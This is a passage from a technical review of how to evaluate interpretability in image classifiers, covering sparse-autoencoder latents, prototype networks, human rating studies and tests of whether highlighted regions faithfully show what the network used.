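Suppose 100 edits each turn a solid breast into a spotted one. The "spotted" latents switch on in 40 edits and off in 5, so Δ_add is (40 − 5) / 100 = 0.35. The "solid" latents switch off in 30 edits and on in 10, so Δ_rem is (10 − 30) / 100 = −0.20. The TAPAScore is 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55.

The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but only 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is ever added and Δ_add is set to zero, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable. The score also depends partly on how well the groups matched the attributes to begin with, because a group can switch off only on images where it was active. If the "solid" latents were active on only 60 of the 100 original photographs, for example, they could contribute at most 0.60.

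### Better matching, weaker response

The table compares the two tests on CUB. The matching results are for CLIP and groups of up to three latents.

| SAE type | Size with the best matching score | Response to edits, CLIP | Response to edits, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | follows the matching score | fairly stable across sizes |
| Matryoshka | 256 | follows the matching score | best at the largest sizes |
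| TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | peaks at 256–512, then falls less sharply |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | roughly level | peaks at 256–512, then falls moderately |

The results for TopK with CLIP show why matching alone isn't enough. Latents in larger dictionaries agreed better with the annotations on real photographs but responded less reliably when the attribute changed. Splitting might explain this. If a large dictionary has separate latents for the spotted breasts of several species, those latents together can match "spotted breast" well on real photographs but fail to activate when an editor adds spots to a species that never has them. Klotz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

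They also calculated the correlation between the two scores across all SAE types and sizes. On CUB it was positive for every matching method and strongest for groups of latents chosen with extra weight on precision. On COCO it was close to zero for groups and negative for single latents, so an SAE with a better matching score was no more likely to respond correctly when an object disappeared.

With CLIP on COCO, both scores rose at first, but beyond about 1,024 latents the response to edits declined for TopK and BatchTopK. JumpReLU's declined only at 4,096. Matryoshka kept improving up to 2,048, although its scores were lower overall. The "sports ball" latent that fires on tennis scenes suggests one reason a good match can mislead. If balls mostly appear in tennis scenes, such a latent matches the label well, but it should stay on when the editor removes the ball but keeps the court.

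These declines are the other reason Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. That advice is probably a starting point, since the best size for Matryoshka in the DINOv2 column was at the other end of the range.

### Latents that should have stayed the same

A high TAPAScore would mean little if an edit also switched latents for many other attributes on or off. Klotz and colleagues therefore measured how often the groups for unedited attributes changed, counting a change in either direction as 1. The average was 0.12 on synCOCO, with almost no difference between SAE types. On synCUB it was 0.21, ranging from 0.18 for TopK to 0.24 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

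They describe these values as low and conclude that such changes cannot explain the high TAPAScores. That is reasonable for random changes, because switches on and off cancel out in the TAPAScore. But 0.21 is not negligible, since across CUB's 312 attributes it would mean that a typical edit flips about 65 groups that should have stayed the same, though many of these groups share latents. A figure for an untrained SAE would help show how much of this is noise. Someone testing a single label would benefit from checking which other groups flip with it.

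### Objections to edited images

An image editor may change more than the intended attribute. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check for this, in which a segmentation model outlines the region that should change, and the method requires enough change inside the outline and very little outside it. This check would catch an altered background, but it would miss an unwanted change inside the outline, such as a bird's breast turning brown when the edit was only meant to add spots.

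That second kind of error is a particular concern in synCUB because the reference photographs come from the species in which the attribute is most common. If the editor copies anything else from them, it is likely to be a trait that usually accompanies the attribute, and the test is supposed to hold such traits fixed. The compression experiment also shows that traces invisible to a person can change the similarities a network computes. One control would be to run the same editor on a photograph without changing the attribute and check whether the latents' activations still change.

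Some attributes cannot vary alone. Spots need a second colour, so turning a solid breast spotted also changes its colours. Turning a head yellow normally turns the crown yellow too. Other attributes could vary separately, but an editing method may have learned to change them together. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that when an earlier method made faces look older, it put dark patches on some women's chins, because older men in the data more often had beards.

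Independent attributes are much easier to test. *TEVI* (2026) used pictures of digits and set their colour, thickness and other properties with known transformations. Its SAE had one latent for each of 26 attribute values, and each latent's direction was fixed to CLIP's embedding of the value's name. The paper measured AUC, the chance that a latent is more active on a random picture with an attribute than on one without it. AUC was close to 1 for a latent's own attribute and about 0.5, or chance level, for unrelated ones. Named directions can therefore separate attributes cleanly in simple pictures, but the attributes of birds are not independent in this way.

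Another objection is that users will never encounter the altered images. This has some force against the head-on-stomach experiment, because ordinary photographs don't contain noise calculated to fool a particular prototype. That experiment shows that high similarity doesn't guarantee a sensible match, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary matches go wrong. The objection is weaker against compression, because compressed images are common. The unusual combinations in synCUB are deliberate, because a latent that fires for spots only on species that normally have them doesn't quite deserve the name "spotted breast".

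### An edit tests the label, not the decision

Klotz and colleagues describe TAPAScore as causal validation. The cause is the attribute in the picture, and the effect is the latent's activation. The test doesn't use a classifier, so a latent could pass the test on every edit and still not influence any prediction. ProtoPNet's similarities do feed into its class scores, but Nauta and colleagues measured only how much the similarity changed, not whether the predicted species changed.

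Adding a classifier to the experiment would not by itself show whether the latent affects the prediction. Suppose an edit adds spots to a plain breast, the "spotted breast" latent switches on, and the predicted species changes. The latent may have caused the new prediction, but the edit also changed the rest of the embedding, and the classifier could have used any of those changes instead. To test the latent's own effect, one has to keep the photograph the same and change the latent's activation directly.

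## Asking people whether they see the same concept

Annotations and edited images can test a concept's label, but they don't show how a person understands the concept in an explanation. Several groups have asked people directly, and their results seem to conflict. Participants in one study accepted about 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes, while those in another found only 20% of them fully useful. Much of the conflict arises because the studies' questions measured different things.

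### What each task measures

| Task | What the participant does | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rating similarity | says how alike a prototype and its matching patch look | the network and the person judge similarity in the same way |
| Picking the odd image out | finds the image that does not belong with those activating a concept | the other images visibly share something |
| Naming the concept | describes it in words | the images suggest a name, which may be wrong |
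| Predicting the model's output | says which class the model chose, or where a latent is active | the person can follow the explanation |
| Telling right predictions from wrong ones | judges a prediction by its explanation | the explanation helps people catch errors |

Naming is the only one of these tasks that produces a label, and somebody still has to test that label on new images. The result of the odd-image task depends heavily on the choice of intruder. A blue car among red wings is easy to spot, but finding it doesn't show whether the others belong together because they are red or because they are wings. The studies below use two related tasks, in which people choose the more focused of two sets of images or sort a prototype's patches into groups.

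### Believing explanations of wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on CUB, along with two methods that explain predictions with heatmaps.

In Kim and colleagues' agreement task, a participant sees one prediction with its explanation and says how confident they are that it is correct. In the distinction task, the participant sees four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and picks the correct one. The researchers hid the species names so that participants could not rely on knowledge of birds. They also simplified the explanations, because pilot participants found the originals overwhelming. For ProtoPNet, they kept the matched patches but removed most of the technical detail. For ProtoTree, which can involve ten decisions,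 they asked participants to make only the last two.

| Result | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct option chosen out of four | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The difference between the first two rows, which shows how much the explanations helped, is about 20 points for ProtoPNet but only 3 for ProtoTree. Individual scores varied widely, so each ProtoTree figure has a standard error of nearly 5 points. ProtoTree's participants judged 53.6% of all predictions correctly, which is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The tree format probably wasn't the problem, because the same people scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree.

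The agreement task cannot show how much of this belief the explanations caused. No group judged predictions without explanations, because the species names were hidden and participants would have had no basis for judging. Some participants may also tend to say yes whatever they are shown. The distinction task avoids that problem because participants must choose one of four options. For the two prototype networks, however, it used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether people would notice an error. With Grad-CAM, one of the heatmap methods, participants' accuracy on this task fell from 71.2% on correctly classified birds to 26.4% on misclassified ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

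Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to its match. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant. Their p-values are consistent with about ten data points, so the ProtoPNet estimates are very imprecise, but they give no evidence that people and the network agree.

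Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they saw their scores, on a scale where 3 means fair and 4 means good.

### Why the studies disagree

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi and colleagues criticised HIVE for asking for finely graded ratings, because people may understand the grades differently, and for hiding the networks' similarity scores. They also objected to marking patches with rectangles, because a rectangle can include part of the bird when the similarity map highlights the background. They outlined the strongest part of the map instead.

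The study tested six prototype networks on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Participants compared two items at a time and could also answer "both" or "none". The table includes SPARROW, a version of ProtoPNet with extra loss terms meant to make its prototypes more coherent.

| Network | Prototype judged interpretable | Prototype and match judged similar | Model's decision predicted correctly |
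|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

In the first column, "interpretable" means that participants judged the marked region to contain only relevant, identifying parts of the subject. They imagined somebody pointing to the region and saying that the picture shows a bird because of this part. A patch on a bird's head passes this test even if nobody can tell whether the prototype stands for the head's colour, its shape or the stripe above the eye. TesNet's 95% is therefore good evidence that its patches lie on the subject, but much weaker evidence that each one stands for a single nameable concept.

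The similarity results bear more directly on whether the learned concepts match human ones, and they are poor for every network. The wording of the instructions may have lowered the scores somewhat. Participants were asked for the more similar of two pairs, so they might have picked only one even when both were similar. But the instructions for the first column had the same form, and two networks scored about 90% or more there.

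Davoodi and colleagues also describe a TesNet that classified the cats and dogs with about 88% accuracy using only seven prototypes, one per class. The prototypes looked very different from the regions they matched. Such a classifier labels a photograph correctly whenever it is closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, even if the match doesn't look convincing to a person.

Participants could solve the task behind the last column without understanding the pictures. They saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph, each with a class number and a relative confidence, and guessed which class the model had chosen. They could do this by adding up the confidences for each class number. Davoodi and colleagues also removed photographs for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the model's decision. ProtoPool scores low partly because its prototypes belong to several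 classes. Its top ten prototypes alone would reproduce only 12% of its original decisions on CUB. ProtoPNet's 96% shows that people can easily follow how it adds up evidence, but not that they recognised the concepts behind the numbers.

In another early study, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) examined whether prototypes helped people identify a class. They chose ten ImageNet classes that required no expert knowledge and showed 15 people the prototypes. Participants found 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues add "100%" to that description, which probably means that every participant had to agree, and that would be a much stricter standard than acceptance by one rater at a time.

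ProtoTree does well on one question and badly on the other because its prototypes don't belong to particular classes. A prototype near the top of the tree may show a clear part of some object and still be useless for recognising a snowmobile. In one example, the prototypes on the path to "snowmobile" suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow. When participants guessed the class from its prototypes, they were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. ProtoPNet can score this high despite its low share of useful prototypes because there were only ten classes to choose from, so one or two informative patches can be enough to identify the right one.

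### Showing several patches and splitting mixed prototypes

In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) designed ProtoConcepts to make it clearer which property of a patch matters. It replaces each prototype vector with a ball in the embedding space. All training patches inside the ball count as equally similar to the prototype, so the explanation can show several of them.

A large ball can collect patches with little in common, and a small one may contain none. When Ma and colleagues applied the method to ProtoPool with a starting radius of 4.0, only about 61 of the 202 prototypes contained any patches. Removing the empty ones lowered accuracy to 81.5%. With a radius of 4.5, about 188 prototypes remained and accuracy was 85.2%.

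The user study comparing ProtoConcepts with ProtoPNet used ten test photographs and the two classes that the model considered most likely for each. Participants saw the most active prototypes for both classes and guessed which class the model had predicted. About 50 people answered each version of the survey. Accuracy was 62.1% with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, and only the ProtoConcepts result was reliably above chance. ProtoPNet's participants scored 96% on nominally the same task when they could see class numbers and confidences.

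The improvement of about 11 points supports showing several patches, but ProtoConcepts is a separately trained network, so its prototypes may be clearer for other reasons. The statistical test also accounts for variation between participants but not between photographs, and ten photographs are a small sample of the model's explanations.

An example from Ma and colleagues shows how a patch can look meaningful but suggest the wrong label. ProtoPNet explained its classification of a male ruby-throated hummingbird with a patch showing a red throat, the feature a birder would use to tell the male from the female. In the ProtoConcepts version of the network, the patches for a similar prototype suggested a broader concept that included the grey head and its transition to the body, with red or grey on the throat. Someone who saw only a red-throated patch would probably have confidently named the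 prototype "red throat".

Looking at several patches can also reveal that a prototype mixes unrelated parts. In *Personalized Interpretability*, 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets, inspected prototypes from PIP-Net. When they found a prototype inconsistent, they sorted its patches into concept A, concept B or something else. The method then copied that prototype and trained the two copies on different groups of patches, keeping the rest of the network fixed. Finally, it refitted the copies' weights in the last layer.

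| Dataset | Judged inconsistent | Judged more consistent after splitting | Agreement between participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

An automatic search had already picked the ten most suspicious prototypes for each dataset, so the high shares of inconsistent prototypes show that the search finds prototypes people also consider mixed, but they do not describe PIP-Net as a whole. The ratings after splitting are harder to interpret because participants were judging the result of their own sorting, and there was no comparison with prototypes split at random.

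Purity on CUB, measured independently of these ratings, rose from 0.84 to 0.90 when the automatic search also chose the groups, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On the pet images, participants often disagreed about how to sort the patches, perhaps because some prototypes mixed more than two concepts. A split that satisfies one user may therefore not satisfy another.

### Raters who are not birders

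Most participants in these studies were online workers who were not selected for their knowledge of birds. In HIVE this was deliberate, since a birder could identify the species and ignore the explanation. Davoodi and colleagues argue that participants only need to know what a bird is. That is enough to judge whether a patch lies on a bird, but not whether a prototype captures the mark that separates two similar sparrows.

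Non-experts are better able to judge the attributes in CUB, which workers on the same platform labelled in ordinary terms such as belly colour. Birders would need to judge whether a concept matches their own vocabulary. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal study would involve experts or real users of an application.

Screening can also affect the results. Davoodi and colleagues admitted only workers who answered all seven practice questions as the researchers expected. This removes careless participants, but it may also remove attentive ones who see similarity differently.

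### Studies of autoencoder latents

Human studies of SAE latents in image models are still rare, as Chiaburu and colleagues noted in September 2026. The main ones from 2025 and 2026 used quite different tasks.

Pach and colleagues ran a user study to validate their MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's activating images are to each other. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each asking which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer was compared with the score. The two agreed 82.8% of the time, averaged over score differences spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Agreement was only 56.6% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, but 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score can therefore distinguish a very coherent latent from an incoherent one, but it is little better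 than chance at choosing between two with similar scores.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, analysing about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed their quality checks. They trained TopK SAEs on patch embeddings from six vision transformers. For each transformer, they tested the 500 to 1,300 latents that contributed most to a classifier's predictions on a fixed set of photographs.

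In earlier studies of single neurons, people judged which of two new images activated the neuron more. Colin and colleagues checked this task by replacing the informative example images with ones that activated the neuron only moderately. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, above the 50% expected from guessing, so they could evidently rule out some answers without understanding the neuron. With the informative examples, they were right 83% of the time for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. The examples therefore improved accuracy more for the transformer, even though its final accuracy was lower.

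To prevent such guessing by elimination, Colin and colleagues used two other tasks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a latent, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image that also activated it strongly. In one task, they clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph. A location score of 50 means they clicked a spot with average activation. In the other task, they described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent, measured with a language model's embeddings.

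| Image encoder | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained with class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's latents, although DINOv2 had the lowest location score and the lowest agreement. A name that seems obvious may therefore be unreliable, which is a particular concern because so much SAE research uses DINOv2. The encoders' ranking may partly reflect how well the same SAE settings suited each one.

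Latents that were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to locate and describe. Across the six encoders, the correlation between this property and the location score was 0.91, but six data points cannot establish a general rule.

Colin and colleagues also used CLIP to check whether each description fitted image crops from the places where the latent was most active. Average similarities ranged from 0.253 to 0.274, compared with 0.19 for descriptions of other latents. A description can pass this check and still be wrong if it names something else that the crops share. The clicking task tests where people expect a latent to be active in a photograph that activates it, but not whether they can tell when it should be inactive.

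In a small study, Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to describe two latents, which most participants recognised as "branches" and "water". Participants then predicted how strongly each latent would respond to different parts of new images. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. The language model Gemma did better using only captions, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.88.

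The study tested whether Gemma could stand in for people when scoring latents. Across 14 images, Gemma tended to predict well on the same images as people did, with a correlation of 0.62. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. Six further images did not activate the latent. Gemma recognised this for four of them, and only seven of the 16 participants did so for all or nearly all. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions, which suggests that a vague name like "water" may be enough to recognise a latent's best examples but not to predict when it will not activate.

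## Testing whether prototype explanations show what the network used

Participants in these studies judged prototype explanations by their highlighted patches, and most probably assumed that the highlighted pixels produced the score. Supporters of prototype networks consider the explanations faithful by construction, because they consist of the same steps as the decision. Elhadri and colleagues summarise the argument: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. In ProtoPNet, some of these steps are exact, but the highlighted region is an estimate.

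### The exact steps

ProtoPNet's class score is a weighted sum of its prototype scores. In the earlier sparrow example, the head prototype contributed 3.93 to the score for the clay-coloured sparrow. Deleting that prototype lowers this score by exactly 3.93, from 3.21 to −0.72, and raises the score for Brewer's sparrow from −0.52 to 1.44, so the prediction changes. A heatmap computed afterwards for an ordinary classifier doesn't allow such an exact calculation.

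However, Tomczyk and colleagues point out that any network with a linear last layer, not just a prototype network, computes its class scores as exact sums. An ordinary ResNet-50, for example, computes each class score as a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers that mean nothing to a user.

Projection is exact too, in the designs that use it, but a patch's vector also contains information from elsewhere in the photograph. The patch the user sees may therefore not show everything the prototype represents.

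In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek show that these two steps guarantee little. They took ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, and gave it prototypes from photographs of cars. Their best version still classified 85.7% of CUB's birds correctly, compared with 87.2% for bird prototypes. The sums in its explanations were still exact, even when the main evidence for a least auklet was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight.

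Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are at most explainable, not interpretable, and can create a false sense of security because people look for resemblances that confirm the explanation. Their result shows that a network can have good accuracy and exact sums even when its prototypes make no sense to a person. Because they altered the network deliberately, it doesn't show that prototypes are arbitrary in ordinary use. For uses where security matters, they suggest concept bottleneck models, which they did not test. The wing scores that relied on the head in Saralajew and colleagues' audit are a reason for caution about those models too.

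### How much of the picture one cell depends on

ProtoPNet enlarges a 7 by 7 similarity map for display, and each cell of the map covers a square of the image 32 pixels wide. The cell's receptive field, meaning all the pixels that can affect its value, is usually much larger.

A convolution with a 3 by 3 filter computes each output from a block of 3 by 3 inputs. After a second such layer, each output depends on 5 by 5 of the original pixels. Networks also shrink their grids along the way, so neighbouring cells come to lie further apart in the photograph and each later filter reaches further. The width of the receptive field grows by this rule:

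new width = old width + (k − 1) × j

Here k is the width of the filter, and j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells in the layer's input. In ResNet-34, the field is 11 pixels wide after the first convolution and pooling step. The four groups of layers that follow widen it to 59, 179, 547 and 899 pixels. The photograph is 224 pixels wide, so every cell in the final grid can depend on every pixel.

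Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, report that the average receptive field covers the whole picture for most encoders used in earlier prototype networks. The smallest they found, for VGG-19, covers about 70% of it. They therefore question explanations that attribute a score to a box around the top 5% of the enlarged map.

They also object to enlarging the map at all, because this assumes that a cell's position in the grid matches where its evidence is in the photograph. A network could swap the rows and columns of its grid and still compute the same prototype scores, but the enlarged map would highlight the wrong place. Smooth enlargement also makes 49 scores look like a separate measurement for every pixel.

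A receptive field shows which pixels can affect a score, but not by how much. Pixels far from the cell may have almost no effect, so the actual dependence has to be measured.

### Altering only the pixels outside the box

The noise that moved a head prototype's match to the stomach could change any pixel in the photograph. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) use a stricter test in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test photograph, they take the prototype with the highest score and draw a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. They alter only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps calculated to lower that prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels in the box, these changes would not affect it.

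They measure four kinds of change:

location change = 1 − average of (area shared by the old and new boxes / total area they cover)

activation change = average of (g − g′) / g

rank change = average of (r′ − r)

accuracy change = accuracy before − accuracy after

The prototype's score is g before the alteration and g′ after it. The rank r is the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher than this one before the alteration, and r′ is the number after it. If the sparrow's head score fell from 3.93 to 3.00, the activation change would be 24%, close to ProtoPNet's average.

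The table gives results for networks with a ResNet-34 encoder. The second number in each cell is the result after a training change that Sacha and colleagues propose as a remedy.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 13.5 → 1.6 | 8.2 → 2.5 points |
| TesNet | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 2.9 → 0.4 | 5.8 → 1.9 points |
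| ProtoPool | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 4.5 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 3.8 points |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 12.7 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 4.9 points |

With ordinary training, all four networks depended on pixels that their explanations left out. Activation changes are hard to compare between designs because each calculates similarity differently. For instance, ProtoTree's activations changed less than ProtoPool's, but its accuracy fell by more than twice as much.

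ProtoPNet's activation change was only 7.0% with VGG-16 as the encoder, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG-16's narrower receptive field. TesNet stayed robust when they removed its distinctive loss terms, so they attribute its robustness to scoring patches by projection onto a direction instead of by distance.

The proposed remedy has two parts. First, the network processes each training image twice, once in full and once with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and an added loss penalises differences between the two similarity maps. Second, half of the training images have one to six random rectangles covered with noise or grey, so the network learns to work with parts of the picture missing.

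The second pass through the network lengthens training by about 40% on average, while the random rectangles add very little time. Accuracy on unaltered photographs rose slightly for all four networks. The rectangles alone may provide much of the benefit. TesNet's results in the table come from training with only the rectangles, and the same approach reduced ProtoPNet's activation change to 5.0% and its accuracy loss to 1.6 points.

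The test looks for harmful changes, so it shows how much outside pixels can matter. An ordinary change of background might have a smaller effect.

### Repairing the picture

Defenders of prototype networks can reply that these results discredit only the highlighted box. The network still uses the prototype scores in its decision exactly as the explanation states, and a better method could locate the pixels that produced those scores.

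*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) compares the enlarged map with two alternatives. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the prototype's score is to each pixel and averages the result over several noisy copies of the image. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) works backwards through the network from the prototype's score, dividing the score among the inputs to each layer until it reaches the pixels.

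To test each method, they blackened the pixels it ranked highest, up to 2% of the picture, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. If the method is good, the score should drop sharply. They also checked how many highlighted patches were almost entirely background, with less than 5% of their area on the bird. The table gives their results for CUB test photographs with a ResNet-50 encoder.

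| Measure | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet: average share of score left | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree: average share of score left | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoPNet: patches on background | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% | – |
| ProtoTree: patches on background | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% | – |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map did barely better than random pixels. It placed about half of the patches on the background, so a user might have concluded that the network recognised birds by the branches behind them. PRP placed nearly all the patches on the bird, and its better deletion score is evidence that these locations are closer to what the network used. The problem was smaller for ProtoPNet, probably in part because its photographs were cropped to the bird.

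These results partly support the defenders and suggest that a score can depend mainly on a few pixels even when the receptive field covers the whole picture. On the training images that supplied ProtoPNet's prototypes, blackening less than 2% of the pixels removed over 80% of the similarity score. For ProtoTree, it took about 7%. But the deletion test shows only that those pixels were necessary for a high score. They may not have been enough without the rest of the bird.

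Carmichael and colleagues propose a different fix. They calculate the exact receptive field of every cell and give each pixel the highest score among the cells that can depend on it. To test this map, they start with random noise, restore the photograph's pixels in the map's ranked order, and count how many it takes to recover the original similarity score. With a ResNet-18 cut off after its second group of layers, their map needed 4.1% of the pixels, PRP 25.4% and the enlarged map 96.8%. With a ResNet-50 cut off after its third group, the figures were 72.8%, 100% and 97.8%, so PRP did no better than the enlarged map. Which map is most faithful therefore depends on the network and perhaps on the test.

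The choice of map also affects how well prototypes appear to match named parts. For one VGG-16 network, Carmichael and colleagues' map raised the consistency score from 46.8% to 62.0% without any change to the network or its prototypes. For the ResNet-50, it lowered the score from 53.5% to 47.9%. Some differences in published consistency scores may therefore come from how researchers locate the prototypes.

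### Making the network depend on smaller regions

Improving the map does not shrink the region that a score depends on. If a "wing" score depends on the whole bird, a faithful map has to highlight the whole bird, so the explanation is no longer about the wing.

Carmichael and colleagues therefore changed the network as well. Their design, PixPNet, uses encoders with smaller receptive fields, which often stop at an earlier layer. It also adds up only the ten prototype scores for each class, which reduces an explanation from 4,000 scores and weights to ten scores.

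| PixPNet encoder | Average share of picture each cell can depend on | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, stopped at fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, stopped at third group of layers | 100% | 81.8% |

With the first encoder, a pixel outside the receptive field cannot affect the score, which is a stronger guarantee than any test result. Using this encoder lowers accuracy by several points. Carmichael and colleagues call PixPNet the only prototype network that truly localises to object parts, but this can't be true of the ResNeXt version, because every cell can depend on the whole picture.

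Another approach is to divide the picture before encoding it. In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) use a segmentation model to find regions, crop the photograph to a rectangle around each one, and encode each crop separately. In their tests on CUB, ProtoMask reached 73.0% accuracy with the segmentation model SAM2, compared with 68.6% for ProtoPNet and 74.4% for PIP-Net. They did not tune each network fully, so all of these figures are low.

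Accuracy was only 60.1% with another segmentation model, SLIT. Unlike SLIT's regions, SAM2's can overlap and contain one another. Some of SAM2's crops may therefore show most of the bird, which would help accuracy but make the explanation less specific.

### Tests on vision transformers

In a transformer, a patch's vector can depend on the whole image from the earliest layers. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) applied Sacha and colleagues' test to three prototype networks with transformer encoders. InfoDisent and their own ProtoQuant leave the encoder unchanged and train only the layers after it.

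| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent | 0.4% | 0.1% | 13.7 | 16.5 points |
| ProtoViT | 21.7% | 2.9% | 1.3 | 2.6 points |
| ProtoQuant | 20.3% | 0.07% | 0.2 | 0.35 points |

InfoDisent lost more accuracy than any of the older networks, even though its highlighted box and score hardly changed. Evidently, the top prototype can stay stable while pixels outside the box change the decision through other prototypes. ProtoQuant's activations may have changed so little partly because a sharp softmax pushes each score towards 0 or 1, which lets the underlying embedding move considerably before the score does.

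Tomczyk and colleagues used a more drastic test in November 2026. They encoded each explained region without any other patches, so the encoding could not include information from the rest of the picture. In another experiment, they replaced a part's pixels with a plain colour and measured how much evidence the network still assigned to that part. They also compared each part's stated contribution with the effect of removing it from the picture. Their results include PDiscoFormer, which classifies birds from a fixed set of parts that it discovers without part labels.

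| Network | Original accuracy | Regions isolated after training | Retrained with isolated regions | Evidence left after removing the part | Correlation of stated and actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 85.6% | 0.23 |

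The drop in accuracy has two possible causes. The isolated regions lack information from the rest of the bird, and they are unlike the images the network was trained on. Retraining helps separate these causes. PDiscoFormer recovered to within four points of its original accuracy, so unfamiliar input probably explains most of its drop. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT did not recover, which suggests that their regions contain too little information. ProtoViT's regions are particularly small, and its accuracy reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it larger ones.

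The last two columns test the explanations more directly. Most of the evidence credited to a part remained after the part was removed. Some of what remained could be similarity that almost any patch would receive, but the correlations are also low, so the stated contributions were a poor guide to which parts mattered.

ProtoViT did well on the misalignment test, with a loss of 2.6 points, and very badly on this one. The two teams tested different ProtoViT networks, but the results need not conflict. The misalignment test makes small changes to the surroundings, while this one removes them completely, and a network can tolerate small changes to pixels that it still relies on.

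Tomczyk and colleagues' own network, IsoPartFormer, encodes each part separately. It handles interactions only between pairs of parts, and the explanation lists these interactions as separate contributions. The correlation between stated and actual effects was 0.94, and only 5.9% of the evidence remained after they removed a part. When they trained the same design but let all the parts exchange information, the correlation fell to 0.31, so isolating the parts accounts for much of the improvement. Isolation lowered accuracy on CUB from 92.6% to 91.9%.

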